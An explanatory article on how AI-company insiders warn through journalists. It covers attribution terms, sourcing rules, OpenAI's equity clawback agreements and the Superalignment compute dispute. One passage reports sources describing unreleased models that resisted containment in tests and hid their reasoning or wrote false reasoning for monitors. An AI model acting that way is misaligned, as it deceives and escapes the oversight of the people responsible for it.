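# Investigative journalism as an outlet for warnings from AI company insiders

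## What can a reporter do with a warning from inside an AI company?

Investigative journalism uncovers facts that a powerful person or organisation has kept from the public. When it concerns a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, the facts often come from insiders, who are current or former employees, contractors or directors with first-hand knowledge of the company. An insider who thinks something is wrong can tell a manager, the board or a regulator. Some tell a reporter instead, or go to one after the other routes have failed.

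Insiders take warnings to reporters partly because outsiders know so little. On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them unnamed, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers and weaknesses of their systems, but have only weak duties to share any of it with governments and no duty to share it with anyone else. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them much because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them broke no law. The signers accepted that once there was an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, staff should use it first. Until then they wanted to keep the freedom to go public.

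### What insiders warn about

Some warnings concern the contracts that keep staff quiet. A nondisclosure agreement is a promise not to reveal confidential information, and a nondisparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company, even with true or public facts. Companies can back these promises with equity, a share in the company that makes up much of an AI employee's pay. In May 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign very broad versions of both agreements or lose their vested equity, the part they had already earned by working there. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out that signing would have barred departing staff from criticising OpenAI indefinitely.

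Other insiders say that a company has let its safety work slip. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's case collection, *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, includes accounts from April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the safety testing of its flagship models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. Others complain that executives mislead people. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with its members.

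Some warnings are about what the models do. More than 30 current and former workers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said in September 2025 that its Grok model had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios in November 2026, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. They described unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them.

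AIWI found sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders warned anonymously through journalists. Six concerned OpenAI and five xAI. Those proportions may not represent the industry well, since AIWI chose its cases from more than 70 and worked from public sources without contacting the companies.

### From a tip to a published story

Suppose an engineer has an internal email showing that executives released a model before a promised safety test had finished. The example is invented, but its steps are typical.

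An insider would do well to see a lawyer before she writes to anybody, because how she talks to a reporter can itself cause legal trouble. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Working with the Press*, a guide for whistleblowers in the technology industry, gives the same advice. She then looks at a few reporters' past stories, chooses a reporter, and makes contact on her own phone through Signal, an encrypted messaging app, or through SecureDrop, a system for sending documents to a newsroom anonymously. To record their calls in California, she needs the reporter's consent, because it is one of fifteen states that always or sometimes require everyone in a conversation to agree.

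The next step is to agree on the terms of attribution, which determine what the reporter may publish and how the story may describe its source. Reporters treat a conversation as on the record unless they have agreed otherwise, so the insider has to raise this before she says anything that matters. Four terms are in common use, but people disagree about what they mean, and the Handbook's definitions differ from those in the Associated Press' *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024).

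| Term | Associated Press | Tech Worker Handbook |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | The reporter may use everything and name the source | Same |
| Background | The reporter may publish on conditions agreed with the source, usually a job description in place of a name | The reporter may use the information but not attribute it to the source |
| Deep background | The reporter may use the information but may not attribute it to anyone | The reporter may not publish the information, only learn from it |
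| Off the record | The reporter may not publish the information | Some people mean "do not use it", others "use it without my name" |

The term "deep background" is dangerous because an engineer who has read the Handbook and asks an Associated Press reporter for it expects to see nothing in print, but could find her information in the paper. She is safer avoiding the jargon and asking whether the reporter may publish a given fact, whether her exact words will appear, and what the story will call her. At a company with thousands of former employees, "a former employee" gives away little, but "a member of the testing team" may identify her.

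Newsrooms also have their own rules about unnamed sources, and the Associated Press has strict ones. The reporter must tell a manager who the source is. The source must be reliable and in a position to know, and the material must be vital to the story, unavailable by any other route, and information, not opinion or speculation. That last condition matters for AI warnings because many of them are predictions. An anonymous researcher's statement that a model hid its reasoning in a test, which Axios printed, is information. Axios also printed the fear, shared by several of Mills's sources, that executives will choose profit over safety. That is an opinion, and under the Associated Press rule an unnamed source could not supply it.

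The email is more useful to the reporter than the engineer's word. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Media* guide warns that publishers will ask for proof. A document can show what executives knew and when, but it can also reveal her as the source. The Associated Press expects a reporter to explain, as far as possible, how the newsroom got a document that is central to a story, and every detail of that explanation narrows down who could have leaked it. One of AIWI's cases from February 2026 concerns a custom version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team had built to work out which employees could have seen the information in a leaked article. The tool had access to staff messages, email and documents.

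The reporter then looks for a second source. The Associated Press routinely wants more than one, and its standards guidance requires them to be independent, so two engineers repeating the same rumour would not be enough. In rare cases it accepts one authoritative source whose account is so detailed that its accuracy is not in question. Calling the engineer's colleagues carries some risk for her, since a question about something only she knew will point to her. But it can also help her, because once a reporter has spoken to ten people on the team, any of them might have talked first.

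A lawyer reads the draft before publication if the newsroom can afford one. The main worry is libel, a false published statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Companies can sue for it as well as people. In the United States, the plaintiff has to prove that the statement was false and that the publisher was at fault. A plaintiff who is a public figure must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, which is hard to do. Even so, the Reporters Committee's *A Reporter’s Guide to Pre-Publication Review* advises caution with confidential sources where a lawsuit is likely, because a newsroom that cannot produce its source may have trouble showing that the story was true. The legal review does not replace fact-checking. Newsroom lawyers have to assume that the reporter got the facts right, according to a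 Lenfest Institute guide to running a newsroom.

Last, the reporter asks the company for comment, often in a "no surprises" letter that lists the main findings and sets a deadline. *Seeking Comment for Your Investigation*, from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), gives a range of a day to a month for the reply; one consortium allowed four weeks for its most complex projects, including the Panama Papers. The letter should not disclose where the information came from, but the company will learn from it that somebody has talked, so the Handbook suggests that sources ask in advance when it will go out. The reply can also improve the story. At a journalism conference that GIJN covered, Alix Freedman, then head of ethics at Reuters, warned that it is dangerous to assume a company is lying when it denies something, since the people issuing the denial may not know the truth. In the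 Axios case, an Anthropic spokesperson pointed out that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work, which readers need to know to judge the insiders' fears.

### What a newsroom lacks

A reporter cannot make anyone hand over a document or answer a question under oath. If the engineer's email mentions a test report the reporter has never seen, she can ask the company for it, but the company can refuse. AI companies also don't have to publish much about how they run themselves. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that this makes it very hard to know how well any of them is governed.

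A newsroom cannot fine a company, withdraw a model or reinstate an employee either. Nor can it stop the company from firing its source. It can keep her name secret, and in many US courts a reporter has some legal right to withhold it, but this won't protect her job if the company identifies her by other means. The newsroom can still threaten more publicity. Freedman said that Reuters writes follow-up stories when a company retaliates against a source, and that a call explaining this policy is often enough to prevent retaliation. I expect that to work best on companies that still care about press coverage.

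### The people a story can move

So a story changes something only when it leads people to use powers that a newsroom lacks. Those people fall into five groups: the company's staff, its investors and partners, its customers and the public, government, and the courts.

Staff can refuse work, organise or leave. After Google forced out Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI ethics, an open letter in her support drew 7,000 signatures, and AIWI credits the affair with changes to how Google organised its AI ethics research. But employees do not always side with the critics. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, an employee revolt and pressure from investors brought him back within four days.

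Investors and partners supply AI companies with money, customers and computing power, and can withhold these or make them conditional on reform. They also stand to lose if the company does badly, so a damaging story may make them want reform, or just want the story to be forgotten. Investors can sell their shares more easily than they can change the company. Anthropic's shares, for example, have traded publicly since 19 November 2026, but its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

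Customers can cancel, and the public can complain, campaign and vote. But the most serious warnings about AI may concern products that customers and the public have never seen. Mills's sources were frightened by unreleased models, which nobody can boycott.

A reporter's story can prompt legislators, regulators and prosecutors to demand documents, open investigations and write new rules. In August 2025 the press published the contents of an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with minors. Attorneys general from 44 states wrote to AI companies, and a Senate investigation followed. This was close to an ideal case for the press, because Meta's own lawyers had approved the 200-page document and voters hardly differ on the subject. A disputed test result from an unreleased model would give an attorney general far less to work with.

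Courts can compel evidence and testimony, award damages and order a company to stop doing something, but only after somebody sues. A news story can supply the facts for a case. Courts may award a whistleblower only a modest sum. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won both of the cases he brought and received about £10,000. AIWI describes him as still unemployed.

This pressure falls on whoever controls the company, and control of OpenAI has changed. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) explains that the nonprofit's board answered only to the founding mission of making AI benefit all of humanity. The board could therefore dismiss Altman on 17 November 2023 without a shareholder vote. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI announced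 that it had turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated mission and consider people other than its shareholders. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, initially held 26% of the new company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors 47% (OpenAI, *Our structure*). The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) notes that it would keep this power even if it sold its 26%. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, though the chief executive ordinarily decides whether to release one. The *OpenAI Report Card* objects that the two boards are almost the same, because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed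 to restrain.

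## How did reporters expose OpenAI's equity clawback agreements, and what changed?

An equity clawback is a contract term that lets a company cancel or take back equity an employee has already earned. OpenAI's paperwork had included such terms since 2019, but almost nobody outside the company knew about them until May 2024. That month Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, published two stories about the agreements that OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign. Six days after the first story, OpenAI released most former employees from their promise not to criticise the company.

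### Daniel Kokotajlo refuses to sign

Kokotajlo, a researcher, had quit OpenAI by 18 April 2024, according to *OpenAI Exodus*, a survey of that spring's departures. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do whatever a person can. He turned down OpenAI's exit agreement.

The refusal became widely known through the online forum LessWrong. In *simeon_c's Shortform*, the user simeon_c suggested that donors repay Kokotajlo some of the money he had probably lost. Kokotajlo replied that he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined, but had taken on no new obligations when he left. He said the equity he gave up had probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to stay free to criticise the company, though he didn't yet know what he would say,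 and he was "a bit scared of media attention". simeon_c later guessed that the thread had given Piper some early leads.

### 17 to 23 May 2024

By Friday 17 May 2024, the technology press was asking why people were leaving OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its Superalignment team, had resigned that week, and former staff were saying very little. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) offered one reason for the silence. Piper had seen the exit agreement, which forbade former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Piper named Kokotajlo as someone who had given up a huge sum by refusing.

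OpenAI missed Piper's deadline, then sent a statement saying it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

On Saturday 18 May Altman apologised on social media. He repeated that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity, but acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. He said his team had been fixing the paperwork for about a month and that any worried former employee could contact him. In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, admitted that the provision dated from 2019 and took responsibility for how long it had lasted.

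Piper's second story came out on Wednesday 22 May. By then Vox had hundreds of pages of leaked documents that cast doubt on the apology. Kwon had signed a letter telling departing employees that they had to sign a release to keep their vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret agreement. The papers that set up the holding company for staff equity contained several clauses that let OpenAI take back vested equity or block its sale. Altman had signed those papers on 10 April 2023. Piper recalled checking the signature page, finding that all three signatures were Altman's, and messaging her boss on a Sunday night to ask if she could call.

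Altman's signature does not prove that he had read the clauses, since chief executives sign many papers drafted by lawyers, but OpenAI did little to support his account. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the papers without his knowledge, Kwon replied only that the company was sorry for the distress and was working to fix the problem. In the blog commentary *OpenAI Fallout*, Mowshowitz (2024) found it highly implausible that the executives hadn't known. He also pointed to exit documents with the same kind of terms that Lightcap had signed on 29 April 2024, when the company was supposedly already correcting them. Even if the executives hadn't known about the terms earlier, these documents mean that the pressure on departing employees continued after management had noticed it.

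Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on the same Wednesday, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). That evening OpenAI gave Vox a fuller statement, saying it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from those they had signed, unless the clause bound both sides. On Thursday 23 May it wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) confirmed that the release covered most former employees.

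### How the contract worked

OpenAI, a private company, paid staff partly in units that gave them a stake in its for-profit arm. Staff assumed the company couldn't take back vested units, just as it couldn't take back salary it had already paid.

*Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, an online post about the employees' legal position, describes a line in the hiring contract that required departing employees to sign a "general release" or lose even their vested units. A general release is a promise not to sue over past disputes, so a new employee who read that line would have had little reason to expect a lifelong ban on criticism. The ban appeared only in the release itself, which OpenAI handed over when the employee was leaving. Because the release was secret, people who had signed it couldn't warn their colleagues.

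The departure letter allowed 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Piper reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. One departing employee asked for another week and OpenAI refused. Another asked for two more weeks, and a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". A week is little time to find a lawyer and decide whether to risk millions of dollars, and most departing employees gave in.

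The agreement also penalized anyone who signed and then spoke. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post that tried to work out who had signed, quotes a clause that made the former employee liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur" from a breach.

One departing employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then dropped its threat to cancel his units but told him he couldn't take part in tender offers. Because private company shares don't trade on an exchange, staff can usually sell them only in these periodic sales arranged by the company. If OpenAI excluded him from every tender offer, he would own units he couldn't sell, and the company could still truthfully say it had never clawed back anyone's vested equity.

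It is doubtful that a court would have enforced any of these terms. Contract law generally requires each side to give something in exchange for a new promise, and OpenAI gave employees only equity they had already earned for their lifelong silence. *Call for Attorneys* considers the agreement unenforceable on those grounds, but it was written without seeing the contracts or researching Californian law. Departing employees had to guess whether the agreement was enforceable, with their own money at stake.

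### What a leaver stood to lose

A hypothetical engineer who left OpenAI in April 2024 with vested units worth $3 million, an amount in the range Vox described, had four possible outcomes.

| What she does | What OpenAI's papers allowed | What she has |
|---|---|---|
| Signs in time | She keeps her units and may sell in tender offers | $3 million, and a lifelong ban on criticising OpenAI or mentioning the agreement |
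| Refuses | OpenAI cancels the units | No equity |
| Refuses, and OpenAI turns to tender offers | She keeps the units but can't sell them | $3 million on paper |
| Signs, then criticises OpenAI | OpenAI cancels the units and claims damages | No equity, and possibly a debt |

If the units made up 85% of her family's wealth, as Kokotajlo estimated his did, refusing would leave the family with about $530,000 out of $3.5 million. She would also give up any later growth. The price staff received in early 2024 valued OpenAI at $86 billion. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported a sale under negotiation that valued it at $500 billion, 5.8 times as much. At that valuation, her $3 million would have grown to about $17 million, or somewhat less after new investors diluted her share.

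Former employees who signed still faced limits on selling their equity. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported that in at least two tender offers, OpenAI had capped former employees' sales at $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current staff. CNBC also found a clause that let the company buy back former employees' units at any time at "Fair Market Value". Former employees said they had told the tax authorities that their units had a fair market value of $0 when they received them, and asked whether OpenAI could take them for nothing. The company replied that it had never required a repurchase at $0.

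OpenAI has consistently said that it never took back anyone's vested equity. That may be true even though Kokotajlo left believing he had lost his. According to the papers, he would lose his units if he refused to sign. OpenAI may never have completed the cancellation, and simeon_c later wrote that it gave the units back after Piper's reporting. If nearly everyone signed, OpenAI would rarely have had to cancel any units.

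### Why the story held up

The allegation was that OpenAI had written certain terms into its contracts, and Piper had the contracts, so she did not have to judge whether a model was dangerous or predict what it might do. She also had emails in which the company applied pressure, and accounts from several former employees. Four experts in employment and labour law advised her on whether the practice was normal. One, the Californian attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

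Vox then published the main documents, and on 23 May added three versions of the exit papers, so readers could check the quotations. Many departing employees had received the same standard form, so publishing it did little to expose a source. OpenAI didn't dispute that the papers were genuine, which would have been hard to do after Altman had apologised for what was in them.

The documents don't show how much criticism the agreements prevented. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* estimated that more than 500 people may have signed, and argued that their silence had misled the public into thinking they had no complaints. But one former employee who had signed commented under the post that fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions. They had assumed the ban didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, and thought other things did more to keep people quiet, mainly confidentiality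 agreements and the informal ways an AI company can make life harder for critics and their colleagues. If that experience is typical, ending the nondisparagement agreements removed a real threat but didn't make insiders much more likely to speak out.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's emails of 23 May left some former employees unsure what they had been released from. One, who had worked there in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit and gave staff no equity, reported that the email lifted only the nondisparagement term and a ban on poaching staff or clients. The secrecy clause still seemed to apply, so this person asked OpenAI for permission to mention the old agreement, and got it. People who joined after OpenAI began to pay in equity seem to have received different wording, saying that the company "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Another former employee pointed out that the original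 agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides. By early June five people had publicly confirmed their release. Others may have received the same email and kept quiet because of the secrecy clause.

OpenAI's promise also did not cover tender offers, as Piper noted on 22 May. On 11 June, CNBC described unequal sales limits and a separate category for people who had gone to work for competitors. OpenAI at first defended the arrangement, saying that splitting the groups avoided delays for current staff and that it couldn't show confidential financial data to competitors' employees. But on 24 June, CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that OpenAI would let current and former employees take part on equal terms. The change seems to have lasted at least until the next big sale, since Fortune (2024) found the looser rules in force for that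 December's tender offer.

OpenAI acted quickly on both occasions, but each time it gave up roughly what the latest story had exposed. It did not volunteer the tender offer reforms in May, although its own documents had used tender offers as a threat. The reforms were easy to make because they did not require OpenAI to delay a product or share power, and the old terms had threatened staff it badly wanted to keep.

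### From Vox to Washington

Kokotajlo was one of the thirteen signers of the 4 June open letter on the right to warn, which asked AI companies to accept four principles. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns, support a culture of open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed. Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024) describes an interview in which William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed, traced the principles to the exit agreements and to the firing of a colleague, Leopold Aschenbrenner.

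Kokotajlo, who had been nervous about the media a few weeks earlier, spoke to the New York Times under his own name. He said OpenAI's leaders were "recklessly racing" to be first to AGI, the kind of statement the exit agreement was meant to prevent. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reproduces the remarks.

Other insiders filed an anonymous complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices financial markets and bars companies from obstructing reports to it. On 1 July, their lawyers wrote to the SEC's chair to press for action. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from their law firm, lists four alleged violations: the nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential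 information to federal authorities, they had to keep the agreements secret, and they had to give up the rewards Congress created for whistleblowers. The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure term, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and present staff about their rights.

The letter also went to the office of Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa. The Washington Post obtained it from a congressional source and published it on 13 July. Grassley's office then gave a copy to the Associated Press, which published *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* (2024). Although the insiders had chosen to go to a regulator, press coverage helped them by putting pressure on the SEC as well as on OpenAI. The SEC told Business Insider that it doesn't comment on whether a whistleblower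 submission exists, so outsiders could not tell whether it had opened a case.

Members of Congress drew on the reporting. In a U.S. Senate letter (2024) dated 22 July, Brian Schatz and four colleagues asked Altman twelve questions. They asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent nondisparagement agreements, citing the 22 May Vox story in a footnote. They also asked him to remove any other terms that could punish staff for raising concerns, giving tender offers as an example. Two Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan (2024), repeated Vox's findings in another letter that summer.

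Grassley (2024) wrote to OpenAI on 1 August, after his staff had twice spoken to the company's staff to request records. He asked for copies of the revised agreements, the number of requests employees had made since 2023 for permission to give information to federal authorities, and a list of any SEC investigations. The company had until 15 August to answer. The Washington Post's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) noted that OpenAI had not yet handed over the documents his staff had requested. Altman replied publicly the same day that OpenAI had voided the nondisparagement terms in May, along with its right to cancel vested equity, which he again said had never been used. OpenAI could answer these letters selectively, whereas a subpoena or court order would have been harder to deflect.

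### Anthropic's own terms

In July 2024 Anthropic faced a similar accusation. An online post, based on private information, alleged that the company had asked at least some employees to promise never to criticise it and never to reveal that promise. An Anthropic co-founder replied publicly that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had begun removing them on 1 June, nine days after OpenAI's letter to its former staff, because they conflicted with its mission, but had not announced the change.

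The difference between equity and severance matters because a departing employee can turn down severance and stay free to speak without losing anything she had already earned. But she might still need the money, and a secret promise of silence misleads the public about why she is quiet, whatever the company paid for it.

The co-founder also wrote that earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee contradicted him, saying the agreement they had signed explicitly forbade any mention of its existence, though Anthropic had since released them from it. The company then clarified that everyone was free to say they had signed, even if their agreements had required secrecy. It also promised not to enforce the old agreements against former employees who raised safety concerns. It did not extend that promise to other complaints, and it said it would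 continue to honour mutual agreements.

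## What did reporting on the Superalignment departures establish?

On 21 May 2024, the day before Piper's second story on the exit agreements, Fortune reported that OpenAI had also broken a promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Fortune's sources said the team doing that work never got close to a fifth. Fortune relied on about six unnamed people, while Piper had contracts to show her readers. OpenAI had worded the promise so loosely that it could argue it hadn't broken it.

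### The 20% promise

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 and gave it four years to solve the problem of aligning superintelligent AI, which means getting it to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Leike called this "not a small amount" at the time, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

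OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so chips it acquired later didn't count. But the announcement did not explain how the 20% would be spread over four years. One of Fortune's sources later listed several possible interpretations and said the team never learned which one was right.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips (an invented figure) by July 2023 and kept them all running for the next four years. A chip-year is one chip running for one year.

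| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 2,000 chips | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 chip-years |
| 5% each year | 500 chips | 500 | 500 | 500 | 2,000 chip-years |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 100 chips | 100 | 100 | 1,700 | 2,000 chip-years |

In total, the first reading gives the team four times as much compute as either of the others. The readings differ more early on. When OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, it should have used about 1,670 chip-years under the first reading, 420 under the second and 80 under the third. Even under the first reading, the team's share of the company's compute would have shrunk over time. If OpenAI's stock of chips had doubled every year, it would have had 80,000 in the fourth year, and the team's 2,000 would have been 2.5% of them.

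The announcement was also vague about who would get the compute. Its opening lines linked the 20% to the new team's effort. Further down, OpenAI said the 20% was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the team its main bet, and said it expected many other teams to contribute.

### Two resignations and a dissolved team

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI, and said he was confident it would build safe AGI. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reported the next morning that Leike had followed within hours. In his first post, Leike wrote only "I resigned".

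On Friday 17 May he gave his reasons on X. Goldman and Kahn (2024) quoted him in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* as saying he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, until they reached a breaking point. He wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. He didn't say how much compute the team had received.

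Leike's thread is better evidence than an anonymous quotation because he posted it under his own name and had run the team. Sutskever's kinder farewell is harder to interpret. Vox reported on the same Friday that OpenAI's exit papers penalized criticism, so readers could not tell whether a departing employee's praise was sincere.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever's Exit* (2024) broke the news that day that the team itself was gone. According to the article, OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research and that another co-founder, John Schulman, would lead its alignment work. OpenAI told Axios that this change had begun "weeks ago". If so, the company had started to break up the team before its leaders resigned, and the resignations may have been partly a response. According to Fortune's sources, however, Leike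 had already left when OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team. Both accounts could be true if managers made the decision before they told the staff.

Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) also described the dispute over whether disbanding the team was a bad idea. Google and Meta had scattered their own safety teams in similar ways, and all three companies argued that safety work does more good when it is spread throughout a company. Critics replied that a separate team is more likely to get resources and a say in decisions. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the companies' argument but granted that the critics had good reason to doubt it.

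Altman answered Leike by agreeing that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". On Saturday Greg Brockman, the company's president, published a longer post in both their names, which said OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. In the parts of these posts that Axios and Fortune reported, neither man denied that the team had been short of compute.

### What Fortune's sources said

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) explained how the shortage came about. OpenAI set each team's compute budget every quarter, and researchers could request extra capacity, called "flex" compute internally, between budget meetings. The sources said the Superalignment team's regular budget was far below 20%, and that senior managers routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer,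 was involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Fortune.

The team still published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. But one source said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then regretted it. He never returned to work at OpenAI, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. The sixth source said the problem had existed from the beginning. If the five were right, the team may have suffered from a feud among executives, but if the sixth was right, OpenAI had neglected its promise even while its chief scientist was there to defend it. The disagreement makes the rest of the account somewhat more believable,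 since sources who had coordinated their story would probably have agreed on this too.

All the sources wanted anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. So the agreements that Vox had exposed four days earlier also made Fortune's story harder to check. Readers couldn't tell which sources had worked on the team, which had only worked near it, or whether any held a grudge.

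Kahn's story cited no budget sheet, rejected request or internal message. One quarter's allocation table would have largely settled the matter, but fewer people would have had access to it than to a standard exit agreement, and publishing it could have exposed whoever leaked it. Kahn also didn't report how often OpenAI refused other teams. Chips were scarce, and if managers turned down most flex requests, the refusals are weaker evidence of their attitude to safety, although the low regular budget would still need explaining.

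The headline's claim that OpenAI "never delivered" goes a little further than the evidence. In May 2024 the company was ten months into a four-year promise, and under the third reading in the table it could have given the team 1% and still been on schedule. But after dissolving the team, OpenAI could no longer deliver anything to it. OpenAI therefore broke its promise if it had promised the compute to the team, but it could still say it had time if it had promised the compute for work on the problem.

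Quartz repeated the findings soon afterwards and also got no immediate reply from OpenAI. It added no sources of its own, so its article does not independently confirm them.

### OpenAI's answer to the senators

OpenAI did not respond to Fortune, but it did reply to five U.S. senators who wrote to it on 22 July 2024. Their first question was whether OpenAI would honour its 20% commitment, and a footnote cited Kahn's story. The senators asked what steps OpenAI was taking to keep the promise or, if it did not plan to keep it, what percentage it was actually devoting.

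Kwon replied on 31 July that OpenAI continued to uphold the commitment and had always meant it to cover safety efforts across the company, not one team. His answer on this point did not include how much OpenAI had spent so far. Altman then posted that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety across the company, according to NDTV (2024).

Altman left out "secured to date", which makes the commitment sound much bigger. In the invented example, where the stock of chips doubles each year, 20% of the total would be 16,000 chips in the fourth year instead of 2,000. He also widened the purpose from controlling superintelligent systems to safety in general, which makes the promise much easier to keep, because OpenAI could count routine testing of each commercial product toward it.

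OpenAI had some basis for saying that the compute was never for one team, since it wrote in its 2023 announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But it also described Superalignment there as additional to its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT, so counting that work towards the 20% would contradict the announcement.

The reply is also indirect evidence that Fortune was right. OpenAI knew how much compute the team had used, and if the amount had been close to 20%, publishing it would have settled the dispute. Kwon and Altman instead argued about whom the promise was for.

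### The New Yorker's figure

In April 2026, the New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman and OpenAI. According to the technology newsletter Tech Brew, it found that the Superalignment team had received only around 1% to 2% of compute, on the company's oldest hardware. This figure is more precise than Fortune's "never came close", and the hardware detail makes the shortfall look worse because older chips do less work in the same time.

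The New Yorker had hundreds of pages of internal documents, but the ones Tech Brew described seem unlikely to contain this figure. They were secret memos by Sutskever about Altman's conduct and notes by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, who left OpenAI more than two years before the team existed. The figure may well come from people's memories, and some of those people may also have spoken to Fortune.

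No plausible adjustment brings the 1% to 2% figure near 20%, but how it compares with the 5% reading also depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is a share of the July 2023 stock, it is well short of 5%. If it is a share of all the compute OpenAI was running at the time, and the company had doubled its compute since the promise, then 2% would equal 4% of the 2023 stock, which is close to 5%.

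### How many safety staff left

After reporting on compute, Fortune covered staff departures in August 2024. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 staff had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained, a loss of nearly half. He described those who left as "individually giving up", though he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons.

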